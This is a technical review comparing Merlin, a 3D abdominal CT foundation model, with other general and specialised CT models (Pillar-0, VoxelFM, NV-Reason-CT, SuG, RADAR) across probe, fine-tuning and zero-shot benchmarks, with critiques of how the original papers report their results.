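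NIH wrote that the chest was "completely absent" from Merlin's training and that Merlin did as well as or better than models "trained exclusively on chest scans". Both statements are wrong. Abdominal scans include the bottom of the lungs, and "lower thorax" is one of the 12 sections into which the team split Merlin's training reports. Fluid around the lungs is one of the 30 findings on which the team tested Merlin at Stanford and one of the 24 chest conditions. Two more of those 24, liver cysts and liver masses, aren't in the chest. NIH could fairly have said that Merlin had little training on the upper chest. Also, CT-FM, the rival that Merlin only equalled, wasn't trained only on chest scans.

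The probes also learned from nearly four times as many scans as Merlin did. The experiment therefore shows that Merlin's embeddings contain useful information about the chest, but not that Merlin can diagnose chest disease on its own. *NV-Reason-CT* describes a test without a probe, on 3,002 scans from CT-RATE. Merlin's AUROC was only 0.593 with CT-CLIP's standard prompts, though it scored higher with a different wording. CT-CLIP scored 0.733, but it had the advantage of training on scans from the same source.

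### Other chest tests

In *DALE-CT*, Damron, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) at the University of Kentucky compared Merlin with several chest models under one protocol. They trained probes on CT-RATE to detect 18 abnormalities, then applied them unchanged to a second chest dataset, RAD-ChestCT. Finally, they trained new probes on RAD-ChestCT. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT, old probe | RAD-ChestCT, new probe |
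|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 0.604 | 0.512 | 0.580 |
| CT-FM | 0.767 | 0.572 | 0.727 |
| Merlin | 0.781 | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| COLIPRI | 0.848 | 0.747 | 0.798 |

In the first column, Merlin is far ahead of CT-CLIP and roughly level with CT-FM, which confirms the Merlin team's result. But COLIPRI, a newer chest model that also learns from reports, is clearly better than Merlin. So are the five chest models that Damron and colleagues trained, which scored between 0.795 and 0.825 on CT-RATE. Those five process single slices, which makes it less likely that good results on the chest require 3D processing, as the Merlin team suggests they do.

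CT-CLIP's low score may be due more to the probe than to the model. A well-trained probe should do at least as well as text prompts on the same embedding, yet CT-CLIP scored 0.604 with a probe and 0.733 with prompts. Damron and colleagues replaced each model's own method of combining its features, which may have discarded useful information from CT-CLIP. If the Merlin team's probe was also a poor fit for CT-CLIP, Merlin's 24.7% lead is exaggerated.

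The other two columns show how much a probe depends on the hospital where it was trained. Merlin's AUROC dropped by 0.124 when the probe was applied to the second dataset, and retraining the probe there recovered about half of the loss. Merlin's original probe held up better than CT-FM's. In the Merlin team's chest experiment, the training and test scans both came from site 3, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would work at other sites.

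### The tasks that the team tested only at Stanford

The Merlin team reports no results from other hospitals for phenotypes, five-year disease prediction or report writing, which make up 93% of the 752 tasks. Other groups have since tested the report writer on outside scans, and it did poorly. For organ outlines, the team used a public dataset from outside Stanford, but both the training and test scans came from that dataset, so this didn't test whether Merlin works at a new hospital either.

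The gap matters most for phenotypes, because diagnosis codes depend on how a hospital treats and bills its patients as well as on disease. Wu and colleagues examined this problem in ACT, using chest scans and the same phenotype system as Merlin. They trained probes for 221 phenotypes and found the radiology report phrase that best matched what each probe had learned. A phrase about calcified arteries, which are a sign of age, came first for 20 phenotypes, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. For cancer that had spread, the top phrases described drains, stents and earlier surgery.

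Such matches don't prove that the probes rely on these signs in any particular patient, and Merlin may behave differently. But a probe that did rely on drains could fail at a hospital that uses them differently. As a possible remedy, the group restricted the probes for 86 phenotypes to medically relevant observations, excluding mentions of devices and procedures. The average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 without the restriction, so the probes didn't need those mentions to score well.

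## How does Merlin compare with other general-purpose imaging models?

In tests by its developers where the models stay frozen and only a small classifier is trained, Merlin beats every other general-purpose model by a wide margin, except one from Google. Most of that lead disappears when every model is fully fine-tuned. Several newer models match or beat Merlin, including Pillar-0, which narrowly beats it on Stanford's own scans.

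### Frozen models and fine-tuned models

Blankemeier and colleagues compared the models on detecting the 30 findings and on predicting phenotypes, once with linear probes on frozen encoders and once with full fine-tuning.

A probe tests the embedding as it stands, while fine-tuning tests how good a starting point the pretrained weights are. For example, an embedding might record a patient's spleen size and body size, when a spleen counts as enlarged if the ratio of spleen size to body size is high. A linear probe can't compute that ratio, but fine-tuning can train the encoder to produce it.

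The table gives Merlin's lead as a percentage of the other models' scores, with all the training labels in use.

| Compared with | Findings (F1), probe | Findings (F1), fine-tuned | Phenotypes (AUROC), probe | Phenotypes (AUROC), fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D vision-language models | 54.7% | 8.1% | 59.3% | 9.4% |
| 2D models lifted to 3D | 32.1% | 18.0% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Image-only 3D models | 41.1% | 8.1% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
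| The 3D ResNets among these | 36.9% | 3.5% | not given | not given |
| Microsoft's MedImageInsight | 33.8% | not tested | 16.6% | not tested |
| Google's CT Foundation | 5.0% | not possible | 7.7% | not possible |

Blankemeier and colleagues present many of these percentages as how much lower the other models scored. They write that the 2D models had a "59.3% lower AUROC" than Merlin, which can't be right. If Merlin's AUROC was near the 0.812 of its main result, a score 59.3% lower would be 0.33, far worse than guessing. If Merlin's score was 59.3% higher than theirs, the 2D models scored 0.51, about the same as guessing, which is plausible. The F1 scores support this second reading. Three of the five 2D models scored about 0.42 with a probe and Merlin scored 0.641, so Merlin was about 51% higher and they were about 34% lower. By the same reading, the 3D ResNets scored about 0.47, which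 is 27% below Merlin, not 36.9%.

Fine-tuning raised those three 2D models from about 0.42 to between 0.556 and 0.576. It doesn't seem to have helped Merlin. Its 8.1% lead over the 2D models implies that fine-tuned Merlin scored about 0.61 or 0.62, slightly below its probe's score.

The comparison with the 3D ResNets is the most informative, because they have the same design as Merlin but had not trained on reports or codes before this test. After fine-tuning, Merlin led on findings by only about 2 points, and the 95% intervals for scores in this test extend about 6 points either way. A near-tie makes sense because the labels for the 30 findings come from the same 15,331 reports that Merlin trained on, so fine-tuning gave the ResNets much of the information that Merlin already had. On phenotypes, their AUPRC was still 17% below Merlin's.

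Probes also put some kinds of model at a disadvantage. One of the two ResNets was trained partly by filling in missing pieces of scans. Harsy and colleagues, who trained their own models in a similar way, cite earlier research in which models trained like this produced features that a linear classifier couldn't separate well, but became highly competitive after fine-tuning. A model can therefore trail by a lot with a probe but only a little after fine-tuning.

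The probe results are more relevant to a hospital that wants to compute one embedding per scan and run hundreds of small classifiers on it. Merlin's advantage is much smaller in the fine-tuning results, which are more relevant to a hospital with thousands of labelled scans for a single important task.

### Google's and Microsoft's models

Google's CT Foundation comes closest to Merlin in this comparison. Its F1 on the 30 findings works out to about 0.61, 3 points below Merlin's. The 95% interval for Merlin's probe runs from 0.574 to 0.701, so the test scans don't clearly show which model is better.

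The Merlin team also compared the two models using a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that can combine an embedding's numbers in more complex ways than a linear probe. Merlin's lead fell from 5.0% to 4.1% on findings and from 7.7% to 3.0% in phenotype AUROC. So Google's embeddings contain more information about the phenotypes than the linear probe could extract. With only a tenth of the labels, the models were about equal on findings, but Merlin led by 14.7% on phenotypes. Merlin had a head start there because its encoder had already been trained on the phenotype labels of the same patients.

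The result is quite good for Google's model, CT Foundation, because Merlin had trained on Stanford's scans and reports and nothing suggests that CT Foundation had. But Google hasn't disclosed the model's training data, so nobody outside the company can say how unfamiliar the task was.

MedImageInsight did much worse on findings. The Merlin team converted each scan into 160 PNG images for it. If these were ordinary 8-bit images, each had 256 shades of grey to cover a range of 2,000 Hounsfield units, or about 8 units per shade. A tumour 20 units below the surrounding liver would then be only two or three shades darker.

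The probe itself may also have hurt MedImageInsight. Blankemeier and colleagues report that MedImageInsight's phenotype AUROC rose by 52.5% when the probe was trained on all the labels instead of a tenth of them. Its final score was roughly 0.70, so it must have started at about 0.46, which is no better than guessing. The probe had probably learned almost nothing from the smaller set, because the team's probes trained briefly and slowly even with all the labels, and a tenth of the data means a tenth of the training steps.

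### Pillar-0 on Stanford's scans

*Pillar-0* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) presents a model trained at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The model consists of four encoders, all trained the same way, for CT of the abdomen and pelvis, chest CT, head CT and breast MRI. Each encoder learned by matching scans to reports, as Merlin did, but without the diagnosis codes that Merlin also used.

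The Merlin and Pillar-0 projects aren't fully independent. Longchao Liu, Long Lian, Yufu Wu and Adam Yala co-wrote both papers, and they knew Merlin well because they had run it on the scans from site 3 in the Merlin study. Ashwin Kumar, a Merlin author, also checked how the Pillar-0 team ran Merlin. The team is therefore less likely to have put Merlin at a disadvantage by accident, though it still had an interest in its own model winning.

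The team produced labels with a system called RATE, in which a language model reads each report and answers yes-or-no questions written by radiologists. There are 366 questions, of which 210 are about the abdomen, such as whether the patient has gallstones. Radiologists checked about 7,300 answers from 80 reports and agreed with every one. Most of those answers must be "no", because few patients have any given condition, so the check is weaker evidence of how well RATE recognises rare findings.

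RATE counts a finding as absent if the report doesn't mention it, whereas Merlin's own test leaves such scans out. The team then trained a linear probe for each finding on each model's frozen embeddings. It trained the probes much more thoroughly than the Merlin team did, with a learning rate 100 times as high and 1,000 passes through the data instead of 10.

On Stanford's test scans, 202 of the abdominal questions had at least one positive case. The table gives the average AUROC.

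| Model | Scans used to train the encoder | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | Many kinds of medical image | 0.721 |
| MedGemma (Google) | Many kinds of medical image | 0.726 |
| MedImageInsight (Microsoft) | Many kinds of medical image | 0.749 |
| Merlin | Stanford | 0.806 |
| Pillar-0 | UCSF | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0, retrained | Stanford | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0, trained further | UCSF, then Stanford | 0.849 |

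Merlin is far ahead of the three large companies' models, all of which process slices separately. This supports the claim by Merlin's developers that general 2D models are poor at abdominal CT. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the Pillar-0 team rescaled each scan for MedGemma and Lingshu between that scan's lowest and highest intensity. In another experiment, the same preprocessing lowered Pillar-0's score by 4.6 points.

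Pillar-0 leads Merlin by 1.6 points, even though its UCSF version had not been trained on any Stanford scans before the team trained the probes. That version was trained on nearly three times as many abdominal scans as Merlin, so the version retrained on the same Stanford scans as Merlin is a better comparison of methods. It still led by 1.6 points. The averages are reported without confidence intervals, so it's hard to say how reliable a lead of this size is. The version trained on both hospitals' scans leads by 4.3 points, which is more convincing and fits the Merlin team's forecast that more data would help.

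### What Pillar-0 does differently

Pillar-0 applies several brightness and contrast settings, called windows, separately to each scan and feeds the results to its encoder together, like the red, green and blue channels of a photograph. Radiologists choose a window to suit the tissue they are studying. A bone window, for example, covers a wider range of intensities than a soft-tissue window.

Merlin rescales CT values from the range −1,000 to 1,000 Hounsfield units to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a tumour that measures 60 units differs from surrounding liver that measures 100 by 40 ÷ 2,000, or 0.02. With a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240, the difference is 40 ÷ 400, or 0.10, which is five times as large, and the network doesn't have to learn to amplify it.

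The second change is the encoder, called Atlas. It divides an abdominal scan of 384 × 384 × 384 voxels into 262,144 blocks of 6 × 6 × 6. A standard transformer compares every block with every other, which is about 69 billion pairs. Atlas compares blocks at several scales, so the work grows only slightly faster than the number of blocks. It processes a scan in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 38.8 seconds for a standard transformer with the same input. This efficiency lets Pillar-0 take in seven times as many voxels as Merlin.

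The third change is a much larger text encoder. Pillar-0 uses a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters to turn reports into embeddings, and trains only the image encoder and the small layers that connect it to the language model.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of two of these changes on Stanford's data:

| Version of Pillar-0 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.822 |
| One intensity range, set by each scan's extremes | 0.776 |
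| Small text encoder (125 million parameters) | 0.766 |

Without either the intensity windows or the larger text encoder, Pillar-0 would score lower than Merlin's 0.806, so its new image encoder alone does not explain its lead. Merlin might also gain from these changes, but probably less than 4.6 points from the windows, because it already clips every scan to the same fixed range, which is better than a range that one piece of metal can stretch.

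Agrawal and colleagues attribute Pillar-0's gain over Merlin to improved methods, but part of it may come from more computing power. The Merlin team deliberately limited how much it used. In training, Pillar-0 compares up to 256 scans and reports at a time, while Merlin compares 18. Before training on scans, Pillar-0's encoder trained on everyday photographs for 33.5 hours on 32 H100 processors, which is over 1,000 processor-hours. Merlin trained for 160 hours on a single A6000, a much slower processor.

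### The 366 findings at UCSF

On UCSF's own test scans, Pillar-0 had the highest AUROC on 319 of the 366 findings and Merlin on 6. This count is unfair to Merlin because 156 of the findings concern the chest, head or breast, and Merlin never trained on head scans or any kind of MRI. Pillar-0 had a separate encoder for each of these three regions, trained at UCSF.

The abdominal results are a fairer test, and Merlin still did badly. Pillar-0 averaged 0.864 and MedGemma came second with about 0.78, so Merlin scored no higher than that. At Stanford, Merlin had led MedGemma by 8 points. Merlin's embeddings seem to lose much of their advantage outside the hospital where Merlin was trained, even with a new probe trained on local labels.

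| Finding at UCSF | MedGemma | MedImageInsight | Merlin | Pillar-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.907 |
| Gallbladder removed | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.784 | 0.974 |
| Spinal fracture | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.706 | 0.831 |
| Free air in the abdomen | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.872 | 0.929 |
| Bowel obstruction | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.902 | 0.950 |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 0.899 | 0.769 | 0.915 | 0.882 |

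Pillar-0's largest leads in this table are on the gallbladder, a small organ, which suggests that its finer resolution helps. Counting wins gives these large gaps the same weight as trivial ones and includes findings too rare to measure. For example, all five models scored below 0.30 on choledochal cysts, a rare malformation of the bile ducts, most likely because there were too few positive scans.

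The table also shows that Merlin scored much higher with a trained probe than with text prompts. When Wu and colleagues tested zero-shot Merlin in Pennsylvania, its AUROC was at most 0.58 for bowel obstruction and 0.65 for free air. With a trained probe at UCSF, it scored 0.902 and 0.872. The hospitals and labels differ, but gaps this large suggest that Merlin's image encoder detects these emergencies far better than its zero-shot scores imply.

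### Fine-tuning for bleeding in the brain

Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned Merlin and several other models to detect bleeding in the brain. They used a public set of head CT scans that neuroradiologists had labelled directly, so the labels don't depend on reports. The table gives each model's AUROC on the validation scans after fine-tuning on different shares of the 15,166 training scans.

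| Model | Earlier training | 2.5% of scans | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar-0 | Head CT | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Merlin | Abdominal CT | 0.870 | 0.917 | 0.956 |
| Swin3D-t | Everyday videos | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.959 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | Everyday videos | 0.843 | 0.896 | 0.951 |

With about 380 training scans, Merlin is 8 points behind Pillar-0 and slightly ahead of the networks trained on videos. With all the scans, it is only 1.1 points behind Pillar-0 and about level with Swin3D-t, the better video network. So training on abdominal scans helped Merlin little with head scans. Pillar-0 trained on more than 14,000 head scans, which probably explains much of its advantage when there are few labels.

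### nnFoundation's classification and retrieval tests

Harsy and colleagues' study of nnFoundation, in which nnU-Net did better than Merlin at outlining organs and tumours, also tested the models on other tasks, including classification. The group fine-tuned each model on eight classification datasets and ranked the results for each dataset. The transformer version of nnFoundation had the best average rank, 2.63, followed by CT-FM, CURIA and VISTA3D, three other general models for medical scans. Merlin ranked below all four.

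The leading models' average AUROCs ranged only from 0.739 to 0.749, and the differences in rank between them were within the margin of error. Each model's score also varied considerably from one dataset to another. The results are good evidence that Merlin isn't the best starting point for classification in general, but they don't show which model is.

Merlin did better in image retrieval, where a program takes one scan and ranks others by how similar their embeddings are. The transformer version of nnFoundation came first or second on all five datasets, and the group describes Merlin's performance as comparable. The models stayed frozen in this test, so Merlin does best when nobody adapts the encoder, as it did in its own developers' comparison. Merlin's developers also propose image retrieval as one of its uses.

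The two models also scored nearly the same for report writing on Merlin's own dataset, with BLEU scores of 0.172 for nnFoundation and 0.170 for Merlin, even though Merlin's encoder had trained on that dataset. But reports with similar BLEU scores can differ greatly in content. In the RadMatch test, nnFoundation's reports included about three times as many of the significant findings as Merlin's did.

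### NV-Reason-CT and VoxelFM

*NV-Reason-CT*, from a team led by the chip company NVIDIA, presents a model that gives text answers to questions about scans. The paper compares it with Merlin on chest and abdominal scans.

The chest test uses 18 findings in CT-RATE, the public dataset on which CT-CLIP was trained. The paper collects results from two kinds of test. The NVIDIA team tested each model with text prompts or questions on 3,002 scans. The developers of VoxelFM, a general CT model that learned from images alone, froze each model's image encoder, trained a classifier on it with CT-RATE's training scans, and evaluated the classifier on a slightly older test set of 3,039 scans.

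| Model | F1, prompts or questions | AUROC, prompts or questions | F1, trained classifier | AUROC, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 0.398 | 0.733 | 0.276 | 0.574 |
| M3D-LaMed | 0.305 | not given | 0.426 | 0.740 |
| RadFM | 0.215 | not given | 0.433 | 0.759 |
| Merlin | 0.358 | 0.662 | 0.496 | 0.798 |
| VoxelFM | not possible | not possible | 0.581 | 0.870 |
| NV-Reason-CT | 0.614 | 0.871 | not tested | not tested |

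With a trained classifier, Merlin beats the two general medical models, RadFM and M3D-LaMed, although its training scans didn't cover most of the chest. VoxelFM scores 7 AUROC points higher than Merlin, but its encoder, unlike Merlin's, had already been trained on CT-RATE scans. CT-CLIP does worse with a trained classifier than with prompts, as it did with Damron and colleagues' probe.

Merlin's AUROC rose from 0.662 with prompts to 0.798 with a trained classifier on the same image encoder, so either figure alone could give a misleading impression of the encoder. NV-Reason-CT's 0.871 isn't zero-shot in the same sense as Merlin's prompted result, because the model was trained on CT-RATE scans and on questions about similar findings.

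For abdominal scans, the NVIDIA team rebuilt Merlin's balanced zero-shot test of 30 findings as closely as it could from the released Stanford labels. NV-Reason-CT, which hadn't trained on Merlin's dataset for this task, scored an F1 of 0.753 when it reasoned in words before answering, compared with Merlin's published score of 0.741.

This result is best read as a tie. Merlin's 95% interval, 0.727 to 0.755, includes the NVIDIA model's 0.753, and the two teams tested on different scans because Blankemeier and colleagues never published the list of scans in their balanced test. The NVIDIA team also acknowledges choosing its prompt after trying several on the test scans, which tends to inflate a score. Still, a model from outside Stanford matched Merlin on Merlin's main zero-shot task. The NVIDIA model was trained with far more computing power, on 128 H100 processors.

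### Improving Merlin without retraining it

Kenia and colleagues improved Merlin's zero-shot detection by adding a small network to its frozen encoder. The network takes less than an hour to train once the encoder's features have been computed and stored. The same approach also improved CT-CLIP.

Part of the gain may come from a training target that avoids Merlin's problem with identical descriptions of normal organs. Kenia and colleagues use a language model to mark which organs each report describes as normal, and count all normal examples of an organ as matches for one another. They skip an organ if it is normal in every scan in a training batch, so that training concentrates on disease.

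Kenia and colleagues also compared their full method with a simpler network that handles each organ separately and with two earlier methods for focusing on organs, and theirs did better in their tests. But they trained the earlier methods on frozen features, whereas the original versions train a whole model from scratch. The comparison therefore shows which small addition to Merlin works best, but not which complete model is better.

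### Scores that can't be compared

Merlin now has many published scores for detecting findings. They range from 0.36 to 0.81, mostly because the tests differ.

| Scans and number of findings | How the model was used | Findings the report doesn't mention | Balanced? | Merlin's F1 | Merlin's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 30 | Text prompts | Left out | Yes | 0.741 | not given |
| Stanford, 30 | Linear probe | Left out of training | Not stated | 0.641 | not given |
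| Stanford, 30 (Dahal and colleagues) | Text prompts | Left out | No | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Stanford, 202 | Linear probe | Counted as absent | No | not given | 0.806 |
| CT-RATE chest, 18 | Text prompts | Set by CT-RATE's labels | No | 0.358 | 0.662 |
| CT-RATE chest, 18 | Trained classifier | Set by CT-RATE's labels | No | 0.496 | 0.798 |

F1 depends on the proportion of test scans that are positive, so Merlin's scores of 0.741 at Stanford and 0.358 on chest scans don't show that it is half as good on the chest. AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, but it does depend on which negative scans a test includes. A test that counts unmentioned findings as absent adds thousands of patients whose radiologists saw no reason to comment, and these patients are probably easier to classify than those in whom a radiologist specifically ruled out the finding.

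Comparing a score from text prompts with one from a trained classifier also doesn't show which model is better. Kenia and colleagues test with prompts on the natural mix of scans, so their results should be compared with those of Dahal and colleagues, not with Pillar-0's 0.822. The safest comparisons are between models in the same test.

In such tests, Merlin is no longer the leading general model for CT. Pillar-0 beats it in probe tests on both Stanford's and UCSF's scans, VoxelFM beats it on chest scans, and several models rank above it after fine-tuning. Merlin is still competitive in image retrieval. In the Pillar-0 team's test at Stanford, it was well ahead of the 2D medical models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. Other developers also build on Merlin. For example, the report-writing model Astra connects Merlin's image encoder to a language model. Its developers trained it on 90,678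 scans with reports from several datasets, including Merlin's.

### Merlin's dataset as a shared benchmark

Merlin's dataset may now be more influential than the model. The Pillar-0 team used it for external testing, and for its design experiments so that others could repeat them. Harsy and colleagues used it to test report writing, and the NVIDIA team used it to test abdominal findings. VoxelFM, Jolia and ClinFusion, another model that answers questions about scans, were trained partly on it.

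This popularity makes the dataset a less fair test for comparing models. A model trained on Stanford's scans has an advantage over one that wasn't, even if none of the test scans were in its training set, because it has learned from the same scanners and report templates. Pillar-0 gained 2.7 points on Stanford's test set from further training on Stanford's data.

The groups also don't all divide the scans the same way. The original study had 5,137 test scans, the public release has 5,125, and only 5,082 of those have labels for the 30 findings. These differences are too small to matter much. However, according to the NVIDIA team, the report-writing model Resolution Meets Reduction trained on 19,361 of Merlin's abdominal scans. The official training set has only 15,314, so that model must have used scans officially reserved for validation or testing.

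Other groups could measure an F1 directly comparable with Merlin's 0.741 if they had the list of scans in the balanced test and the exact prompts. Until those are published, groups can report AUROC on the released labels, state how they treated unmentioned findings, and run Merlin themselves on the same scans as their own model.

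## Can a general model replace specialised CT tools in practice?

So far, developers have mostly used general models as a starting point for building specialised tools, rather than as a replacement for them. They adapt a broadly trained model to one question or a short list of questions, and test each answer separately. A model trained by Merlin's method did much worse than single-tumour tools at detecting four cancers. But newer general models are catching up, and one, RADAR, outscored 23 of 26 radiologists in a test on abdominal scans.

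### What each kind of tool offers

A radiologist has to check every organ on a scan, whatever the reason for ordering it. Agrawal and colleagues argue that commercial detectors of lung nodules or brain bleeds have therefore had a limited effect on radiology's overall efficiency, since each one helps with only a small part of the work. A general model could help with much more of it.

A general model could also need fewer expert labels. In *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》，可通过腹部CT识别146种病症*, the journalist 季 (2026) reports a claim by DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, that a model for a single disease usually takes two years to train because it depends on manual annotation. DAMO has experience of both approaches. Before its general model, RADAR, it developed tools for pancreatic, stomach and bowel cancer and for aortic dissection, according to DoNews' *全球首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上Science，阿里宣布开源*.

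A third argument is that one system is easier to maintain than a dozen. This is true for the hospital's IT department, which has one program to install and monitor, but less true for the developer. If all the outputs depend on the same weights, a change that improves detection of kidney stones could worsen detection of appendicitis, so the developer has to recheck every finding after each update.

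The first argument for specialised tools is accuracy. A pancreatic cancer detector can crop the scan to the pancreas and examine it at full resolution, while Merlin has to fit the whole abdomen into 224 × 224 × 160 voxels. A few hundred well-chosen scans can also test whether a narrow tool works, and its users can learn when it fails, for example on small stones or after surgery. A general model can fail differently on each finding, and some of its errors are hard to anticipate, such as Merlin's reports of hysterectomies in men.

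### Sybil and its successor

Sybil is a specialised tool that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one low-dose chest scan. Radiologists can't make this forecast by eye. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned Pillar-0, their general model, for the same task and called the result Sybil-1.5. It estimates the risk for each of the six years and marks suspicious regions on the scan.

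Both models were trained on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large US study. The group compared them on held-out NLST scans and on scans from two hospitals, Massachusetts General in Boston and Chang Gung Memorial in Taiwan.

| Test scans | Number | Gain in concordance index | Sybil, one-year AUROC | Sybil-1.5, one-year AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST | 6,282 | 0.030 | 0.915 | 0.945 |
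| Massachusetts General | 8,821 | 0.059 | 0.859 | 0.908 |
| Chang Gung | 12,280 | 0.019 | 0.951 | 0.968 |

The concordance index rose from 0.810 to 0.869 in Boston and from 0.815 to 0.834 in Taiwan. The Boston result is the most convincing, because chance alone would produce a difference in one-year AUROC that large less than once in 1,000 tests, compared with about 3 or 4 times in 100 for the other two results. The paper prints the same confidence interval, 0.912 to 0.990, for both models in Taiwan, which is probably a copying error.

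Peter Mikhael, Sybil's first author, also co-wrote the Pillar-0 paper, so the group is unlikely to have run Sybil badly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of broad pretraining, because Sybil-1.5 also has a newer image encoder.

Sybil-1.5 is itself a specialised tool, built to answer one question, and its developers still needed the NLST's scans, annotations and years of follow-up to train it. Its starting point is different, though. Agrawal and colleagues note that the best models for such tasks still tend to start from networks trained on everyday images or rely on hand-designed features.

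A general model is a good starting point only if its earlier training suits the new task. Pillar-0 had been trained on 86,411 chest scans before it was applied to the NLST. In the group's test on bleeding in the brain, Pillar-0's head CT version needed about 380 labelled scans to reach an AUROC of 0.95. The better of the networks trained on everyday videos needed about 7,600, and Merlin needed about 11,400. Merlin therefore didn't reduce the need for labelled scans on this task, since a network with no earlier training on medical scans needed a third fewer.

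### Single-tumour tools against Merlin

Specialised tools have beaten Merlin most clearly at cancer detection. In *Super-Generalist*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested general and specialised models on cancers of the colon, liver, pancreas and stomach. The specialised tools were four nnU-Nets, each trained to outline one type of tumour. The group, led from DAMO Academy, also tested its own model, SuG, which combines the two approaches.

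The table gives AUROCs on two collections. MedVL-CT69K contains scans with radiology reports, and LesionSegAbdomen contains scans on which people had outlined the tumours.

| Cancer | nnU-Net, MedVL | Merlin, MedVL | SuG, MedVL | nnU-Net, LesionSeg | Merlin, LesionSeg | SuG, LesionSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.872 | 0.626 | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Liver | 0.795 | 0.632 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
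| Pancreas | 0.786 | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.951 |
| Stomach | 0.747 | 0.665 | 0.952 | 0.915 | 0.533 | 0.927 |
| Average | 0.800 | 0.666 | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.565 | 0.961 |

The nnU-Nets beat Merlin in all eight comparisons. On the outlined tumours, Merlin was barely better than guessing for three of the four cancers. This fits its weak results on tumour outlines in the tests by Harsy and colleagues, and its general difficulty with small, local findings.

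The "Merlin" in this table is probably a version that Zhang and colleagues retrained on each collection, not the model that Stanford released. On the chest dataset CT-RATE, they report an AUROC of 0.728 with text prompts, while the released model reached at most 0.662 in the NVIDIA team's tests. If they did retrain it, the table shows the limits of Merlin's method with prompts, and a classifier trained on labelled tumours might perform better with the same encoder.

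One general model, ViSD-Boost, slightly outscored the specialised nnU-Nets on MedVL-CT69K, averaging 0.818 against their 0.800. It learns from scans and reports without tumour outlines. It scored much higher than the nnU-Nets on the pancreas (0.947 against 0.786) but much lower on the liver (0.645 against 0.795). On LesionSegAbdomen, the nnU-Nets led it by 18 points.

The nnU-Nets and the general models each did better on the kind of data they were trained on. LesionSegAbdomen supplies the outlines needed to train the nnU-Nets, and MedVL-CT69K supplies the reports needed to train the general models. A specialised tool's average can therefore drop from 0.947 to 0.800 on scans from elsewhere, although differences in how the two collections define a cancer case may explain part of the drop.

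### Adding specialised training to a general model

SuG had the advantage of training on both collections. In the first of its three training stages, the model learns to outline organs, the four types of tumour, and "any lesion", a category that merges all the outlined tumours. In the second, it uses its organ outlines to collect the image features inside each organ and matches them to the report's sentences about that organ, so information about the pancreas no longer has to share one embedding with the rest of the abdomen.

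The third stage trains the program to locate lesions. For a phrase that describes a lesion, the program computes how strongly each position in the scan matches the phrase. Training raises the match scores inside the lesion's outline and lowers them outside it. If the report doesn't mention a lesion in that organ, the program ignores the outline because it may be a false alarm.

Before the group added any specialised training, these maps separated tumour voxels from other voxels with an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance. The full model scored 0.908. One practical advantage of an outlining tool is that doctors can see where the model has found something and check it quickly.

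The group also measured what the additions contribute to diagnosis:

| Version | General diseases | Four outlined cancers | Local lesions without outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.802 | 0.751 | 0.749 |
| With outlining tasks | 0.847 | 0.816 | 0.817 |
| Full SuG | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.892 |

Outlines of four cancers also improved the detection of local lesions that nobody had outlined for training (last column). A developer might therefore gain some of the accuracy of specialised tools across many diseases by paying for expert outlines of only a few.

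SuG outperformed the nnU-Nets for every cancer on both collections, but its lead on LesionSegAbdomen averages only 1.4 points. It leads by almost 14 points on MedVL-CT69K, though much of that could come from having trained on that collection's reports. Testing both on scans from a hospital that supplied data to neither could show how much. The nnU-Nets are also weaker baselines than finished cancer detectors. The comparison doesn't include the pancreatic cancer detector that the Merlin paper cites, although the detector's first author, Kai Cao, is also one of SuG's authors.

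SuG also leads on Merlin's own test set. On balanced scans, its AUROC was 0.852 and its F1 was 0.808, compared with 0.824 and 0.745 for Merlin. Merlin's F1 almost matches Stanford's published 0.741. On the full test set, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.816 for Merlin, well above the 0.72 that Dahal and colleagues found with re-created prompts. Merlin may therefore rank scans better than that earlier test suggested, if the difference comes from the prompts and not from retraining.

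### RADAR against 26 radiologists

RADAR is the strongest evidence that a single model can read abdominal scans broadly and well. DAMO Academy developed it with the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University and other institutions, and *Science* published the work on 18 September 2026. The code and weights are public.

The developers trained RADAR on more than 400,000 abdominal scans taken with contrast dye, about 26 times as many as Merlin had. Like SuG, RADAR first identifies the organs and then links each one to its description in the report. According to the abstract on the model's download page, *RADAR*, this produced 15 million pairs of image regions and text, or roughly 37 per scan. Nobody had to label the findings by hand, but a version trained on Merlin's public dataset still relied on a specialised tool, TotalSegmentator, for the organ outlines.

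RADAR covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. In nearly 40,000 examinations from ordinary practice, its average AUROC was 0.913. This score can't be compared with Merlin's 0.812 for phenotypes, because diagnosis codes are a different target from findings on the scan and are often harder to predict.

The developers also ran a reader study, in which doctors interpret a fixed set of scans under test conditions. It involved 26 radiologists (11 senior and 15 junior) from 14 institutions and scans from 300 patients. On average, RADAR performed better than 23 of the radiologists. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than RADAR.

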